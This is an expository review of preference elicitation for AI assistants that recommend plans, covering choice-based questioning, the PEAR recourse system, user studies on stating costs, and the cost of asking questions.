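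The shifts and the flat come first on both measures. Two other pairs are equally good questions, because people short of time are again the only ones who turn down the shifts, but they are worse recommendations because they leave out the plan that suits those people. So a good question can be a mediocre set of plans, although the best set of plans is always among the best questions.

The proof is short. Write EMC(S) for the expected minimum cost of a set S, and Q(S) for the expected cost of the best plan the assistant can recommend after seeing the person's pick from S. The assistant could always recommend the plan the person picked, so

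Q(S) ≤ EMC(S).

Now take each plan in S, work out what the assistant would recommend if the person picked it, and collect those recommendations into a new set T(S). If the assistant used S only as a question, it would assign each person one plan from T(S). If it showed them all of T(S) instead, each person could take that plan or a better one, so

EMC(T(S)) ≤ Q(S).

Suppose S* has the lowest expected minimum cost of any set of its size, but some other set S is a better question. Then

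EMC(T(S)) ≤ Q(S) < Q(S*) ≤ EMC(S*),

which means that T(S) is a better set of recommendations than S*. This contradicts the starting assumption, so no such S exists.

The replacement step in this proof is also a practical way to improve a set of plans. For example, the assistant can start with the worst pair in the table, refinancing and small cuts. If the person picks small cuts, they must be averse to risk, and the assistant would recommend the shifts. If they pick refinancing, the assistant would still recommend it. The new pair is therefore the shifts and refinancing. Repeating the step replaces refinancing with the flat, which gives the best pair.

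The same argument covers questions that aren't about plans. For any yes-or-no question, the assistant could work out its best plan after each answer and offer those two plans instead. Each person would do at least as well, so no yes-or-no question can be more useful than the best pair of plans, ignoring the effort of answering. Questions with more possible answers, including open questions, can be more useful than the best pair. Viappiani and Boutilier similarly conclude that an assistant gains nothing by asking people to compare plans that aren't available, because some set of available plans is always at least as informative. Behavioural scientists often criticise researchers for using such hypothetical options.

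Viappiani and Boutilier prove a matching result for minimax regret. The set of plans with the smallest maximum regret is also the question that leaves the smallest maximum regret after the least helpful answer. They also point out that the system doesn't need separate phases for asking and recommending, so the user can decide when to stop. Somebody who leaves after two sets has already seen plans they can act on, chosen to suit people like them, which two ordinary questions would not provide.

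If the assistant shows only one set of plans, it gains nothing by learning from the person's pick, because the plan they pick from the best set is already the best one it could recommend. Learning helps when people differ too much for a short list to include a good plan for everyone. Each pick between two plans can at most double the number of final plans the assistant can distinguish between, so ten picks could lead to any of 1,024 plans. The person would read 20 plans instead of all 1,024.

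### Building a set one plan at a time

The equivalence also reduces the computation. Finding the most valuable question directly requires working out the best recommendation after every possible pick from every possible set. Viappiani and Boutilier report that this took two weeks for pairs drawn from 506 products, while finding the best recommendation set, which gives the same answer, took two days.

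Even two days is far too slow for a conversation, so a practical system uses greedy selection, the simpler method described earlier, which adds plans one at a time and chooses the most useful one at each step. It works well because added plans have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. A new plan helps only people for whom it is better than everything already in the set, so it never becomes more useful as the set grows.

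Diminishing returns also give a guarantee. If people pick accurately, a greedy set of k options has at least this share of the value of the best set:

1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k.

This is 75 percent for two options and about 70 percent for three. As the number of options grows, it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

A laptop example from Viappiani and Boutilier shows how greedy selection can miss the best pair. Half of the buyers edit video and care only about speed, while the other half travel and care only about battery life. One laptop is excellent on speed and terrible on battery life, another is the reverse, and two are moderate on both. The moderate laptops have the highest expected utility, at 0.55 each, so the greedy method starts with one of them. It then adds an extreme laptop, for a total value of 0.8. The two extreme laptops are the best pair, worth 1.0. Listing the two laptops with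 the highest individual scores gives 0.6. In this example, the replacement step turns any pair into the best one in a single round.

The percentages apply only when utility starts from zero and is never negative, so using them for costs requires care. De Toni and colleagues define utility as minus the cost but still quote the 63 percent guarantee. Taken literally, this would mean that the greedy set costs less than the best possible set. One fix is to measure how much a plan saves compared with doing nothing. If leaving the $300 gap open costs everyone 10, the best pair saves 8.8 on average. The guarantee for a pair is 75 percent, so the greedy pair saves at least 6.6, for an expected cost of at most 3.4. If leaving the gap open costs 20, the guarantee allows a cost of up to 5.9, which is worse than proposing the shifts alone.

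Greedy selection usually does much better than the guarantee. Viappiani and Boutilier tested it on a database of 187 student flats, with simulated renters who always picked the flat they preferred. Greedy selection did almost as well as exact search and found each renter's best flat after roughly 10 to 15 choices between two flats.

### Ten rounds of choices about a refused loan

De Toni and colleagues applied these ideas to algorithmic recourse in a system called PEAR, short for Preference Elicitation for Algorithmic Recourse. It starts with a formula for the cost of changing one feature, such as income:

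cost of changing feature k = w_k × size of the change + Σ w_jk × s_j.

The weight w_k measures how hard this person finds it to change the feature. The sum covers other features that make the change easier or harder, where s_j is the current value of feature j. For example, a manager may find it easier than a junior employee to get the same raise. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its steps, each calculated from the person's feature values just before that step.

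The weights are unknown, so PEAR starts with a prior over them. In the experiments, the prior was a mixture of six bell-shaped distributions, which could represent groups of people with different typical costs. PEAR then repeats the following steps.

First, it searches for plans that would get the loan approved and have a low expected cost under its current beliefs. From these candidates, it greedily builds a set of two or four plans, and the applicant picks one. PEAR assumes that people usually prefer cheaper plans but sometimes make mistakes:

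P(applicant picks plan I) ∝ exp(−λ × C(I | w)),

where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. It then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(w | picks) ∝ P(picks | w) × P(w).

PEAR raises the probability of weights that make the chosen plans easier for the user than the rejected ones. If an applicant keeps choosing plans that involve more education over plans that involve a new job, PEAR estimates that changing jobs is hard for them.

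Before the next round, PEAR simulates the applicant completing the first step of the plan they picked and builds the next set of plans from there. This lets it learn the costs of later steps as well as early ones. But the later sets are less useful as recommendations because they leave out the simulated steps, which the applicant would still have to take. When the simulated steps lead to approval, PEAR returns to the applicant's real position. After the last round, it averages the weights using their updated probabilities and searches for a final plan from the real position. The applicant can stop earlier if they like one of the plans offered.

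De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR with simulated applicants on census data and credit records. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the plan PEAR would find if it knew the person's true costs, and 1 is the plan it would give without asking any questions. The results after ten rounds were as follows.

| Data | Four plans per round, accurate picks | Two plans per round, noisy picks |
|---|---|---|
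| Census | about 0.09 | about 0.40 |
| Credit records | about 0.15 | about 0.45 |

The paper concludes that PEAR's plans are "at least 50% cheaper" than plans that ignore preferences, although its introduction says up to 50 percent. The regret figures support a weaker claim. A regret score of 0.45 means that PEAR removed 55 percent of the avoidable cost, and because some of a plan's cost is unavoidable, the total cost fell by a smaller percentage.

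The paper's comparisons also show smaller reductions in cost. It compares PEAR with FARE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that searches for short plans. With noisy picks, PEAR's plans cost 49 percent less than FARE's on the census data and 38 percent less on the credit records. For applicants whom the lending model had scored especially low, the reductions were 31 and 18 percent. The paper also compares PEAR with CSCF, which takes into account how one step changes the cost of the next. CSCF's plans cost only about 5 percent more than PEAR's on the census data and almost the same on the credit records, but it found plans for fewer applicants. On the credit records, it succeeded for 57 percent of them, compared with 89 percent for PEAR.

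PEAR also tolerated some errors in its cost formula. When the researchers deleted half of the links between features, the average cost rose from 147 to 176 on the census data, still well below FARE's 286. This is encouraging because nobody will know exactly how one step affects the difficulty of another. But the simulated applicants' weights came from the same kind of six-part mixture as PEAR's prior. The results therefore show that PEAR can identify costs that fit its prior, but they don't show how well it would work for real applicants whose costs follow a different pattern.

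### What mistakes do to the result

If people pick the wrong plan 10 percent of the time, offering the shifts and the flat has an expected cost of 1.88, and the value of the choice falls from 3.2 to 2.52. Asking about time loses exactly as much value if people answer wrongly 10 percent of the time, so mistakes alone are no reason to prefer one method to the other.

The equivalence still holds if people pick each wrong plan with the same small probability, but only for sets of up to k plans instead of exactly k, because each extra plan is another one people can pick by mistake. Suppose the assistant adds refinancing to the shifts and the flat, and people pick each of the two wrong plans 10 percent of the time. The expected cost then rises from 1.88 to 2.28, although adding a third plan could not raise it if everyone picked accurately.

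In the logistic model, which is the standard model of choice mentioned earlier and the one PEAR uses, the chance of picking the worse of two plans whose costs differ by z is

1/(1 + e^(γz)),

where a higher γ means more accurate picks. The expected loss is this chance multiplied by z. Because people mostly confuse plans that are almost equally good for them, the loss is never more than about 0.28/γ for a pair of plans. If γ is 1 in the running example, mistakes raise the expected cost of the pair only from 1.2 to 1.25. Nearly all of the increase comes from risk-averse people, for whom the two plans differ by only 2 points.

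With this kind of noise, the best set of recommendations may no longer be the best question, but Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the gap between them never exceeds that maximum loss. In one of their examples, people choose from five options and make so many mistakes that their picks are close to random. The best question is then the most extreme pair, because people are most likely to notice a large difference. A more moderate pair is a better recommendation, because picking the wrong option does less harm. The gap between the two pairs is small, though, and with this much noise even the best question is worth very little.

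In all of these models, mistakes in different rounds are independent, so further rounds can correct them. But someone who consistently underestimates how tiring evening work is will make the same mistake in every round, and the assistant will become more confident in the wrong profile.

### Comparing features instead of plans

Comparing two complete plans can be hard, especially if each has many steps or the assistant reads them aloud. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) suggest comparing options on only a few features, such as a truck with a coupe or a comedy with a drama, and assuming everything else is equal. An assistant could similarly ask whether someone would rather give up two evenings a week or pay $100 a month more in rent.

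The equivalence doesn't cover such questions, because nobody can carry out a feature. The assistant again has to decide how much it cares about learning and how much about showing good plans. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, handle this by scoring each question as

γ × information value + (1 − γ) × quality of the options on display,

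where γ is now a weight between 0 and 1. Their system shows five films and asks, for instance, whether the viewer would prefer something more or less thought-provoking. In one of their simulations, equal weights worked best. Attending to quality put better films on display during the questioning and, if anything, slightly improved what the system learned.

Biyik and colleagues also compared three kinds of question over 20 rounds with simulated viewers. The viewers either picked a film, answered a question about a feature, or picked a film and then said how it should differ. The third kind worked best, followed by picking a film alone. Feature questions did about as well as the others at first, then stopped helping, partly because the system had only five features to ask about. The third kind requires two answers per round, so its advantage may be smaller per minute than per round.

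For household plans, combining a choice with a comment seems natural. Someone could pick the plan with evening shifts and add that they would like fewer evenings. They would then have a plan, and the assistant would know which part of it to change.

### More than one round

The theorem's second weakness is that a set of plans can be the best question if the assistant asks only one, but a poor first question if it plans to ask several.

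Suppose there are four ways to close the gap. Evening shifts and weekend tutoring raise income, while moving and selling the car cut spending. Each person finds exactly one of these easy, at a cost of 1, and the other three hard, at a cost of 9 each. The four types are equally common. Recommending any pair, such as evening shifts and moving, gives an expected minimum cost of 5.

The assistant could instead start with two mixed plans, one that combines some shifts with some tutoring and one that combines a slightly cheaper flat with a cheaper car. Suppose a mixed plan costs 6 for anyone who finds one of its parts easy, and 9 for everyone else. This pair is worse to recommend, because its expected minimum cost is 6. But the assistant learns from each person's pick whether they would find it easier to earn more or to spend less. In the second round, it can offer them the two pure plans of that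 kind, and everyone ends up with a cost of 1. If it starts with shifts and moving, half of the people choose at random between two plans they find equally hard, and the expected cost after the second round is 3.

Vendrov and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations based on film ratings. An exhaustive search for the most valuable pair of films reduced regret fastest over the first two questions but then lost its lead, taking six questions to bring regret down to about a tenth of its starting level. A much simpler method, which showed the favourite films of two plausible hypothetical viewers, took five. A third method, which looked for the best pair among the five films with the highest expected utility, had the best first question of all but took nine.

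The best series of questions is usually too hard to compute, as De Toni and colleagues acknowledge. These results suggest that the loss from looking only one step ahead is often modest. The loss is also smaller when most people are likely to leave after one or two rounds, because there is then little benefit in offering a worse first set of plans to improve later ones.

### When every plan in the set is impossible

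The theorem also assumes that the person picks something. Suppose the one person in ten who is both short of time and attached to their home can neither work evenings nor move. If they have to choose between the shifts and the flat, their pick is meaningless. But if they pick the flat, an assistant that has overlooked such people will conclude that they wouldn't mind moving.

Vendrov and colleagues note that a choice query can include a "none of the above" reply. Here, the assistant would learn from that reply that the person belongs to the overlooked group, provided that the prior includes that group. It could then propose refinancing, at a cost of 4. The expected cost across everyone is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.48, the same as offering all three plans at once, but nine people in ten have to read only two. The reply also solves the problem with the four plans above, because anyone who finds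 shifts and moving equally hard can reject both, and the assistant then offers tutoring and selling the car.

Still, rejecting a set of plans reveals less than naming the obstacle. Someone who turns down four plans in a row may have one constraint that rules out all of them, which a single question about hard constraints at the start would have revealed. This is a particular problem for PEAR, which can exclude changes that are impossible for everyone, such as growing younger, but represents personal limits only as high weights. The applicant with high medical bills would have to reject spending cuts repeatedly before PEAR learned to avoid them, and if every plan in a set included such cuts, they would have no way to say that they couldn't make them.

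### Choices and language models

Recent work uses language models to fill several of these gaps. One gap is the prior, the assistant's estimate of a user's preferences before it has seen any choices. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses language models for this "cold start", within a standard model of how people choose among alternatives. A language model can probably estimate reasonably well how most people feel about moving or working nights, but it could also repeat common assumptions about groups it has little information about.

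Another gap is that a general-purpose assistant has to update its beliefs after each pick without a purpose-built program like PEAR. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies this with a simulated traveller who repeatedly chooses among three flights. The researchers fine-tuned one model to imitate the recommendations of an ideal assistant that follows Bayes' rule, and another on the traveller's true choices. They then separately examined the model's beliefs about the traveller, its recommendation, and how it got from the beliefs to the recommendation. The title suggests that a model trained this way is still limited more by its beliefs than by how it acts on them.

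Language models can also learn from what people say about the options. In *LILO* (2025), a language model converts free-text feedback into many comparisons between options, which a statistical model uses to estimate the person's preferences. A remark such as "anything is fine as long as I'm home by six" settles dozens of comparisons. *LILO* also describes a rule for choosing pairs by the expected utility of the better option, the same criterion that makes a pair both a good recommendation and a good question.

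*GUIDE* (2026) combines several kinds of question. In each round, the system chooses from a set of possible comparisons and other questions, and a language model words only the chosen one, which reduces the computation needed. One kind of question is designed to find rules that adjusting weights cannot express, such as a refusal to consider any job with night shifts. This addresses PEAR's difficulty with hard constraints. The system can also look ahead to a follow-up question, but it chooses questions by information gain, so it may ask about things that would not change the plan.

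*BED-LLM* (2025) also uses information gain, but has the language model ask a simulated viewer questions about their taste in films instead of offering films to choose from. Its final recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model that chose its questions without using information gain. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated viewer were different kinds of model. This is some evidence that selecting by information gain helps with direct questions too, although a user who stops partway through the questions gets no recommendation.

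A choice also leaves the person's reasons unclear. Someone might choose the flat over evening shifts because they have no time, because they dislike working at night, or because they wanted to move anyway, and each reason affects which plans the assistant should propose next. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two options, then see the system's provisional conclusions in plain language and can confirm or edit them. The system uses both the choices and the edited statements to estimate their preferences. After somebody picks the flat, a budgeting assistant could write "You would rather move than give up your evenings", and they could correct it to say that only weekday evenings are a problem. Such corrections help only if people know what they find costly well enough to notice the assistant's mistakes.

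## Whether people can say what they find costly

Asking people what they find costly helps only if their answers predict how hard they will find the plan. Someone who says evening work would be easy may say a month later that it would be hard, or may keep saying it would be easy and then find it exhausting. Researchers have mostly tested whether answers are consistent, and none of the recourse studies below followed people while they carried out a plan. De Toni and colleagues explain that a realistic test is hard to set up because it needs people who feel that an automated decision about their own lives has treated them unfairly.

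### How well an assistant can guess

An assistant would have little reason to ask users what they find costly if standard cost measures predicted what people would do. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested whether they do, using 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. The workers submitted details such as their education, job position and working hours. Two weeks later, they all received a refusal and five plans based on those details. Some plans changed a single detail, such as adding two hours of telework a day. Others changed ten or more, and could include promotion from employee to company president.

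Participants rated whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. Neither the number of changes nor their total size predicted how reasonable people found the explanation, but this is weak evidence of how demanding they found the plans, because some people doubted that such a small change could explain a refusal. Willingness to carry out a plan is closer to what an assistant needs to know. It fell as plans grew from the smallest changes to moderate ones, then levelled off. An assistant can therefore use the size of the changes to identify very easy plans, but not to choose between two demanding ones.

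Expert guesses about difficulty may do no better. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd workers imagined being refused a loan and chose between two plans. One plan always had the smaller total change, and the other was easier according to difficulty weights that the researchers had set. Participants chose the second plan only 36 percent of the time, less often than chance. The researchers had selected pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so this figure exaggerates how often such weights would fail in ordinary use. But participants' rankings also varied widely, with two people putting changing the loan amount at opposite ends of the scale, so one set of weights clearly didn't suit everyone.

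### Choices that predict later choices

In their main study, Choudhury and colleagues learned separate weights for each of 41 people. In a first session, each person chose between two plans in 25 loan scenarios. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If β_i measures how readily someone would change feature i, the model gives

P(prefers changing i to changing j) = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j)).

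The weight on feature i is w_i = −β_i, and the cost of a plan is

Σ w_i × (size of the change in i) / (range of i).

Rawal and Lakkaraju had proposed this method in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) but tested it only in simulation. The method is appealing because people compare whole plans and never have to assign numbers to costs.

In a second session, participants saw 15 new pairs of plans. In each pair, one plan had the lower cost under the participant's own weights and the other had the smaller total change. Participants chose the plan with the lower personal cost 80.2 percent of the time on average, and only two of the 41 chose it in fewer than half of the pairs. People's choices therefore follow personal patterns that an assistant can learn. But each session took about an hour, and both asked the same kind of question about an imaginary loan. Someone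 who wrongly believed that credit scores are easy to raise could still have chosen consistently.

The second session also tested for limits. Once a participant had chosen a plan, the interviewer made it steadily more demanding, for instance by raising the required monthly income from $5,500 to $6,000 and then $6,500, until the participant switched to the other plan or rejected both. Rejecting both is stronger evidence of a limit than switching, because a participant may switch only because the other plan has become the better one. By the paper's classification, both plans were acceptable to the participant in only 32 of 369 scenarios. One participant would not consider any plan that required a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments.

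Choudhury and colleagues combined limits and weights into a model that first discards unacceptable plans and then picks the one with the lowest personal cost. They report that it predicted the choice in 27 of the 32 scenarios where both plans were acceptable (84.4 percent). They had used the same data to develop the model, so the 80.2 percent figure is better evidence.

Learning from comparisons can take a lot of data. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) found in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that Bradley–Terry methods gave the best cost functions of those they compared, but only when language models supplied extra comparisons instead of people. Those comparisons cannot reflect what is particular to one applicant.

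### Stating preferences directly

Users can state their preferences directly faster than they can make dozens of comparisons. GAM Coach, a tool that Wang, Vaughan and colleagues (2023) describe in *GAM COACH*, first offers five generic plans to people who were refused a loan. They can then rate how hard each feature is to change, from "very easy" to "impossible", set an acceptable range for each feature, and limit the number of changes in a plan. The tool uses these settings to generate new plans.

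Wang and colleagues asked 41 crowd workers to play a refused applicant and search until they found a plan they liked. On average, the workers saw about 15 plans and spent 8 minutes and 38 seconds. In the end, 33 chose plans that the tool had generated after they set preferences, and 8 chose default plans. The study had no control group, and this split may overstate how useful the settings were. About ten of the 15 plans reflected the person's settings, so someone choosing at random would have picked such a plan about 67 percent of the time, compared with the 80 percent of workers who did.

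For 6 of the plans people chose, they had set the loan amount as "very easy" to change, and for 9 they had set it as "impossible". Anyone can ask for a smaller loan, so the people who chose "impossible" probably meant that a smaller loan would be no use to them. Of the participants who set a difficulty level, 28 percent immediately changed it, mostly from "easy" to "very easy" or from "hard" to "very hard". Of those who set an acceptable range, 88 percent immediately changed it. Some of these changes were probably due to people learning how the tool worked, but an assistant still shouldn't treat a first answer as final.

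People seem to want to influence the suggestions they receive. *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu, 2023) reports a one-question survey of 40 students and employees from a mailing list about what they would expect from a bank that had refused them a loan. Sixty percent wanted to influence the bank's suggestions by giving preference scores, and 30 percent wanted several sets of suggestions to choose from. The remaining 10 percent wanted a single list or some other way to express preferences.

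The survey doesn't show that people can give accurate scores. One of its examples was a preference for changing the loan's duration over its amount "by 8:2", but an applicant probably couldn't tell whether their ratio was 8 to 2 or 6 to 4. The same answer option also mentioned ranking one action above another, so some of the 60 percent may have wanted only to rank actions.

*Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024) compares two ways for people to say what they find costly: limits, such as a maximum rise in income, and numerical weights for how hard each change would be. Thirty people played the role of refused applicants and used four versions of a tool, which let them give limits, weights, both or neither. They found a useful plan in 92 percent of attempts with limits, 90 percent with weights and 95 percent with both. Their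 ratings of the plans they found did not differ significantly between limits and weights.

However, weights took more effort and caused more frustration. Twenty-three of the 30 participants questioned how the weights affected the results. One gave some features a weight of 10, but the tool still changed them. It's harder to tell whether a plan reflects a weight than whether it stays within a limit, which a person can see at once. When both options were available, participants used weights less often and chose smaller ones.

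A tool can also restrict what it asks about. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) compared two interfaces in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*. The guided one, based on a method like PEAR, proposed one plan and asked only about the changes in it. The free one could show several plans and let people adjust any feature. Twelve participants rated both on six scales, including efficiency and ease of use. No difference in ratings was statistically significant, but with so few participants, only a very large difference would have been.

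Some participants found the guided interface faster, while others found the free one more exciting because it gave them more plans and more control. Nobody used that freedom to experiment in depth, however. The paper also suggests that people liked the guided interface more the longer they used it, but this rests partly on a reported correlation of 2.6, which is impossible. Because all the participants played assigned characters, the study can't show which interface is better for finding out what they themselves find costly.

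### How reliable are answers about risk?

Psychologists and economists have studied people's tolerance for risk far more thoroughly than their tolerance for other costs. They often ask people directly, for example whether they are generally willing to take risks. They also use behavioural tasks, in which people choose between lotteries or decide how far to pump up a simulated balloon. If both methods measured the same trait, people who called themselves cautious would also act cautiously in the tasks.

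In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and found only weak correlations between self-reports and behavioural tasks. The tasks also correlated poorly with each other. In a companion paper, *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), Pedroni, Frey and colleagues question whether researchers can rely on any single task.

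The self-reports did better than the behavioural tasks. They shared a general factor that also extended to reports of how often people did risky things. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components of human risk preference*, a brain-imaging paper that used the same data, reports a correlation of 0.85 between people's scores on this factor and their scores six months later. Few of the behavioural tasks were nearly as stable.

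Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated that reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, was 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks but 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Agreement between measures was again low.

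Random error explains part of this disagreement. The highest correlation that two measures can be expected to show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39.

A typical question and a typical task would therefore correlate at no more than about 0.39 even if they measured the same trait. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* (2025) gives 0.5 as the usual minimum for two measures of one trait. But error isn't the whole explanation, because the general factor that Frey and colleagues found combines many answers, which removes much of the error, and it still didn't extend to the tasks.

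An assistant can reduce the error by asking more than one question. If k similar questions each have reliability r and their errors are independent, their average has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

At r = 0.61, three questions reach a reliability of 0.82, just above the 0.8 that researchers often expect. At r = 0.25, reaching 0.8 would take twelve gambling tasks, which is more than people will do to get a budget plan.

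Reliable answers may still predict behaviour poorly. Mata, Frey and colleagues note a lack of studies on whether measured risk preference predicts what later happens to people. Attitudes to risk also vary between areas of life, so a person's answer to a general question may not predict how they would feel about a particular loan. Before recommending refinancing at a variable rate, an assistant could ask what the person would do if the payment rose by $100 a month. Unlike a question about their attitude to risk, this would also help show whether they could afford the increase.

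### Predicting time and effort

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun before. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy in the 1970s. When an assistant asks whether somebody has time for a plan, that person may therefore say yes and be wrong.

The recourse studies collected many forecasts of this kind but did not check whether they were accurate. In the GAM Coach study, one participant thought it "very possible" to reduce their use of credit in a short time, while another expected inflation to make this harder. Both forecasts affected which plans the participants accepted, and either could have been wrong.

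Comparing plans removes some of the error. Someone who thinks every task takes half as long as it does will still correctly rank two plans that require only time. But they will misjudge whether either plan fits into their week, and will too readily favour plans that take time over plans that cost money. They may also underestimate some tasks more than others. For example, evening shifts have fixed hours, but the time needed to find a flat, pack and change address is hard to predict.

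An assistant can avoid asking for some of these forecasts. It could estimate how long a task will take, ideally from records of how long it took other people, and ask the user only which hours they have free. In *Follow the Herd*, Madaan and Bedathur go further and infer the whole cost of an action from what people in similar positions did, but this method hides differences between those people.

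A question can also be worth asking when many of the answers are wrong. In the running example, suppose that a share m of the people who are short of time say they have plenty. The assistant gives them evening shifts, and the value of the question falls from 3.2 to

3.2 × (1 − m).

If answering costs 1 unit, the question is worth asking as long as m is below about 69 percent. The people who misjudge their time face a cost of 9, but an assistant that minimised expected cost without asking would have given them the same plan. Only a hedged plan, such as small cuts, would have protected them.

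### When the question shapes the answer

A more basic objection is that people may have no settled sense of what they find costly to report. Many psychologists argue that people partly construct their preferences while answering, from whatever comes to mind, so the form of the question affects the answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated a well-known example, called preference reversal, in the 1970s. Many people choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, yet ask for more money to sell the large-prize gamble.

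Some evidence from recourse fits this view. In a car-loan experiment with 534 people, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima found that participants who had rejected the lender's decision before seeing any plan also judged the plans less feasible, even though annoyance at a refusal doesn't make a plan harder to carry out. In the GAM Coach study, participants set preferences for about half of the features whose effects they had first explored, but for only 14 percent of the others. Exploring may have helped them form preferences, or they may have explored the features they already cared about.

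If people construct their costs as they answer, consistent choices are weaker evidence of what they find costly. PEAR assumes that a person's costs stay fixed from round to round. But somebody who picks the flat in the first round might keep rejecting evening work because they now see themselves as someone who would rather move.

The usual reply is that people have less to construct when they compare concrete options than when they use an abstract scale. A person who can't say whether evening work is a 7 or an 8 may know at once that they would rather do it than leave their home. The results from Choudhury and colleagues support this, as do the complaints about numerical weights. Ratings can also work when they concern something specific. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), questionnaire ratings of suggestions agreed with comparisons made by a separate group of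 people. However, that test examined which methods give more actionable suggestions and did not measure what each person finds hard.

However, lottery tasks are also concrete comparisons, and research on risk finds them less than half as reliable as plain questions about willingness to take risks. One explanation is that people can answer the plain questions from years of experience, whereas few have experience with tasks such as inflating a simulated balloon for money. If so, reliability may depend more on whether a question concerns something familiar than on whether it asks for a choice. Evening shifts and house moves are closer to ordinary life than lotteries are, but nobody has shown that people would make the same choices between such plans six months later.

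### Which questions to rely on

The evidence best supports asking people about their limits, especially how far they could go. Participants in the 362-person car-loan study reported a change they couldn't make in only 72 of 1,810 plan evaluations. Yet the interviews by Choudhury and colleagues found a limit for nearly every feature they probed. Someone may truthfully say they can raise their income but be unable to raise it by more than 20 percent. The simplest question Budde and colleagues propose, whether a feature can change at all, would not reveal that limit. "How many evenings a week could you work?" is therefore a better question than "Could you work evenings?"

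The assistant should usually ask what a person cannot accept before asking them to compare plans, since most of the pairs in those interviews included at least one unacceptable plan. Once the assistant has removed such plans, asking the person to choose between the others is a reasonable way to learn about trade-offs. Labels such as "hard" and "very hard" can serve as a starting point if the person can revise them after seeing the resulting plans. Little evidence supports using exact weights and ratios.

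People's answers about their current circumstances are more reliable than their predictions. Most people can say which evenings they were free last week, but someone who has never worked nights can only guess how tired it would make them. The assistant could suggest that this person try two or three night shifts before committing to more.

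## Whether better plans repay the attention that questions take

A question may waste someone's time even if they can answer it accurately, because the answer may not improve the plan enough. The running example counts the effort of answering a question as 1 unit, but that number is invented. Research on the real burden seems mixed. In simulations, AI agents can drop many of their questions and lose little of their total score, but in studies with people, participants often say they like being asked.

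### What a question costs

To answer a question, someone has to read it, decide what to say and type a reply. They may also have to look something up, such as the notice period in their lease. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, names three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay, and a loss of trust if the agent asks too much. The delay matters little in a chat, where the person is waiting anyway, but it matters more when someone leaves an agent to work for an hour and comes back to find it stopped at the first step. Questions may also affect how carefully people check the result, which *Is That Clear?* (2026) investigates.

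Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ask Less, Ask Better* that counting questions, as many studies do, misses too much. In their example, two shopping agents each ask a customer one question. The first asks the customer to confirm an order, which is pointless because the customer has only one. The second asks whether the customer would accept a particular replacement, which only the customer can decide.

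Their user-attention cost therefore charges for every question and adds two surcharges:

A = Σ [1 + κ_eff × e(q) + κ_val × w(q)], summed over all questions q,

where e(q) = 1 − r(q)/20 and w(q) = 1 − v(q)/10.

Here r(q) is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v(q) is how useful the answer is expected to be, from 0 to 10. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, gives both scores without seeing the user's reply. A question gets a high value only if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. Zhang and colleagues set both weights, κ_eff and κ_val, to 1, so each question has a cost between 1 and 3 units. A question that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value has a cost of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. If its value were 0 because the user had already given the answer, the cost would be 2.2.

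An extra penalty for useless questions arguably counts the same fault twice, since those questions already fail to improve the result. The penalty makes sense only if people find useless questions more tiring than useful ones.

Better plans probably do repay the attention that questions take. Zhang and colleagues had two professional annotators compare pairs of conversations about the same task. In 60 pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. When the annotators chose one conversation as more tiring, it was the one with the higher user-attention cost 75 percent of the time. The value score alone matched 73.6 percent of their choices. Reading effort alone matched 57.3 percent, which is not clearly better than chance, but the conversations differed too little in reading effort to test it well.

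However, the annotators read these conversations without having to answer the questions. A reader may not notice that someone would have to search through a drawer to answer a short question about a lease.

### Fewer questions

Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions agents could ask. They tested eight models: GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.6, Grok-4.3, Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-3.3-70B. The tasks covered retail orders, airline bookings, telecom support and online shopping. GPT-5.5 played the user, who started with a general request and was told to give details only when asked. Exchanges that the company's rules required, such as identity checks, did not count towards the limit.

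With no limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per task and earned 49.4 out of 100 points. The table compares these results with those under each limit.

| Limit | Attention cost saved | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

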